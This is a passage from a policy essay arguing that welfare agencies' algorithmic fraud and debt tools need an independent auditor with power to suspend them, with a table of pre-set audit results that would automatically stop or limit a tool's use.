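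The agency should therefore run the monthly sample, and an independent public auditor should draw the cases, reinvestigate some of them and publish the counts. The auditor needs a complete list of decisions, the model and its past versions, the training data with outcomes, and the right to contact claimants. The agency can keep a few details secret to prevent fraud, but the error rates for each group would give a fraudster little help. DWP withholds much more, leaving out 17 fields from its register entry, including how often it uses the model and how much data it trained the model on.

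The auditor also needs the power to suspend a tool. Most bodies that have examined these systems could only recommend changes, and the monitoring body proposed after Robodebt could have audited systems but not necessarily stopped them. Ministers might reasonably object to an unelected official shutting down part of the benefits system, so the power could be limited to uses that can count against claimants. Payments would continue, and staff would pick files at random while the tool was off. A minister could overrule the auditor but would have to publish the reasons.

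### Audits as ritual, and conditions for stopping

Some critics expect agencies to choose audit measures they can pass, publish a reassuring report and carry on as before. Some evidence supports this view. Rotterdam wrote a bias check but did not use it. DWP calls a referral ratio "notable" if it is outside the range 0.80 to 1.25, but a ratio of 2.80 led only to a promise of retraining. Such audits may do harm by making a doubtful system look safe, as Green argues about human oversight.

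Amsterdam's decision shows that an audit can have consequences. Before launch, when they have less money and reputation at stake, agencies can make this more likely by deciding which results would stop the tool. The limits in the table are examples, and a legislature or regulator should set the actual ones.

| Audit result | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 30 false denials among 865 random denials that relied on the tool | No more denials that rely on it; staff search for others affected |
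| Flagged files contain errors no more often than random ones | Staff select files at random |
| Changing only nationality changes the result in more than 1% of files | The model stays off until a new version passes |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of 100 planted errors | Reviewers decide before they see the tool's answer |
| Auditors cannot reproduce five or more of 100 old decisions | Debt recovery pauses wherever the record is incomplete |
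| After a year, the agency still cannot test for a protected group | Permission to use the tool lapses |

The first limit assumes that the agency may tolerate a false denial rate of at most 5%. Auditors can be confident that the true rate is below 5% if the sample contains 30 or fewer false denials, and above 5% if it contains 56 or more. A count in between is inconclusive, and the agency has to decide beforehand whom such a result will count against. It should count against the agency, for the same reason that the agency has to prove a debt.

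Strict limits will sometimes stop a good tool by chance. If auditors run independent tests on 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The remedy is to test a fresh sample from the flagged group and suspend the tool's adverse uses until the result is in. If the agency could instead dismiss any bad result as chance, the limits would never force it to stop using the tool.
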